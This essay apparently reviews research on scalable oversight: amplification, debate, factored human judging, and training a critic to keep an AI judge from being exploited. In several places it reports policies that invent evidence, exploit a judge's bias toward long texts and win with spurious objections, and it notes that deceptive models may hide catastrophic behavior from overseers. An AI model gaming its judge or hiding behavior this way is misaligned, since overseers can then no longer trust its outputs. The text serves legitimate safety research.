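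But a judge can endorse every reason for a verdict and still be wrong. For example, a medical answer might recommend a drug because of a clinical trial that never took place. The recommendation follows from the reported result, so every outline of the reasoning looks valid. Only a copy that searches for the trial outside the answer would discover the error. Wen and colleagues' policy invented evidence of this kind. An amplified judge therefore needs both careful reasoning and access to facts.

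### How small the pieces have to be

In a follow-up, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to define the difficulty of an attack more exactly. Imagine asking a thoughtful person to make up questions at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that question Q comes up. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so rarer questions are more complex. The proposal can work if the group can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one person.

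Splitting a question does not always produce simpler pieces. Christiano assumes that half the time, a person comes up with a question by thinking of another one and picking one of the N subquestions needed to answer it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it comes up fairly often. A subquestion is then simpler than its parent as long as the parent has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to the subquestion. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, enough to pick one possibility out of 32.

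People could test directly whether the simplest questions are safe. One person trying a question every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would get through 2 million. Christiano thought that if they concentrated on questions that look dangerous, their testing would be as effective as checking 100 million (10⁸) random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

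*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* equates that range to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse gray image. A table listing the person's response to every permitted input could replace a judge this restricted. The limits are so tight because one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others, and a larger group has more members who might be corrupted first.

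The group also loses some of its abilities when its members work only on small pieces. In an example Wei Dai suggested, people who never see a whole sentence translate it worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only recommend a dictionary. A system that judges essays would presumably lose its ability to recognize irony in the same way. Christiano accepted such losses as long as enough restricted copies could still learn what they needed from outside sources, including human experts.

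Christiano had some reason to think that splitting loses less than it seems to. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes him on a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. Each supports a claim such as "it's a cat" with simpler claims about ears and angles, until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed an honest debater could win quite easily.

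### Flaws that the cycle leaves or adds

Even a perfect group procedure would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from people. Every round also trains a network, which can add its own flaws, like those that let gibberish score higher than good answers. Christiano acknowledged this from the start and expected developers to need a separate solution. Hubinger describes one candidate, a form of adversarial training. The person and the previous model look for catastrophic behavior in the new model, and training reduces whatever they find. He warns that a deceptive model might hide such behavior even from a stronger overseer.

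In a later note on his original proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own.

Dai had broader doubts. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its holes before an attacker does. A proof looked very hard because nobody could formally define the attackers it had to cover. Searching for holes looked hopeless against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders, who could find holes the defenders could not. Christiano wanted protection only against attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai replied that such an AI might still find whole classes of holes the defenders had missed. The defenders also rely on people to say which failures are catastrophic, and he thought there were bound to be catastrophes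 people would not recognize.

Christiano's answer was security amplification, which is supposed to make bad inputs rarer without anyone having to find them. If it works, it avoids the first of Dai's problems, but it helps less with the second, because a developer still needs a way to check whether the amplified judge has improved. Christiano thought it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution had made a system more secure.

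Dai also expected splitting to create new errors. Breaking a task into subtasks is like programming, and programmers make mistakes. Someone debugging translation software can spot a bad translation by reading the sentence, but a group whose members never read whole sentences cannot check its work that way. Small pieces also lack the context that gives a request its meaning, so Dai thought restricted judges would read requests too literally without realizing it. Consulting outside experts would not solve this, because a long exchange might corrupt the expert and a short one would leave out too much.

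Christiano considered such misreadings failures of competence. He hoped that a system that was honestly trying to help and let people correct it could recover from them. That may be enough for an assistant, but it is less reassuring for a reward model, because a policy can exploit an honest misreading as easily as a corrupted judgment.

Few researchers developed the proposal further under its original name. When a reader later asked why, another replied that the proposal sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well.

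### People who each judge one step

Christiano had pointed out that people could test much of this by playing the part of the copies. The research organization Ought (2020) ran a similar experiment, using about 50 claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

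| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim split into subclaims with quotes | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

In the last row, the group accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates separately for each row after seeing the results, and other rules lowered the accuracy in the last row to as little as 55%. The improvement from adding subclaims is also too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that quotes help people, but almost none that splitting the argument into subclaims helps them further.

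It also shows how splitting can mislead a judge. Under a less strict rule, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about activists in high school. The quotes described the activists as "kids" and "brats", which fit the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but that information was spread over several passages, and the second expert could reply only with short quotes. A person who had read the whole review would probably have rejected the claim, so dividing the work made it easier for a false argument to succeed, as Dai had feared.

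### Debate before human judges

Debate also helps the judge, by having two AI systems, or one system playing two roles, argue for opposite verdicts, so that each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. For example, a debater could tell the judge that the trial cited in a medical answer does not exist.

The results with people have been mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people debated the answers to questions about long passages. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later experiment, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Other studies had better results when the debaters could see information that the judge could not.

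*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what human judges believed before a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Correct verdicts rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so this rise is no evidence of a real effect.

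Weaker AI models in the judge's role did not correct themselves as people did. If this holds more generally, it is a problem for Christiano's cycle, in which imitators take over from people after the first step, because a procedure that makes a group of people harder to fool might do much less for a group of imitators.

Developers can also use AI to decide which cases people see. In some experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters with various kinds of AI help checked only the 611 examples on which a fact-checking model's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The model was usually right when it was confident, so this is a sensible use of the raters' time on ordinary cases. But a search might find a false statement that the model confidently accepts, and then no rater would see it.

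### A critic that protects the judge and can also fool it

The experiments with human judges measured accuracy, but none trained a system on the judges' verdicts to find out what would fool them. Kenton and colleagues ran such a test with an AI judge. They trained a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

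In the ordinary version, the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same policy also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

Without the critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With the critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak. A policy rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the policy reply to the critique made up for this.

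This is the best evidence so far that assistance can make a fixed judge more resistant to optimized outputs, not just more accurate. But some of the apparent resistance may come from a slower search. To keep the debate version stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so by any given step the policy had had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

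In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long texts. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

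The word limit worked because the researchers had noticed the bias and knew how to counter it. Christiano wanted a procedure that would also protect the judge from weaknesses nobody has identified. The critic may have given the judge some of that protection against the policy, but the judge had none against the critic.

It is also unclear how much assistance helps when the policy is much more capable than its judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to help a weaker judge produce better reward labels, but notes earlier results in which oversight failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger. Those results come from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared systems in four games, including debate and hiding backdoors in code, and then modeled chains in which each system helps oversee a stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight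 succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer, an advantage that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%. Winning an oversight game differs from withstanding a long search for a judge's blind spots, but Christiano's cycle needs each round to make attacks several times harder, and in these examples oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows.
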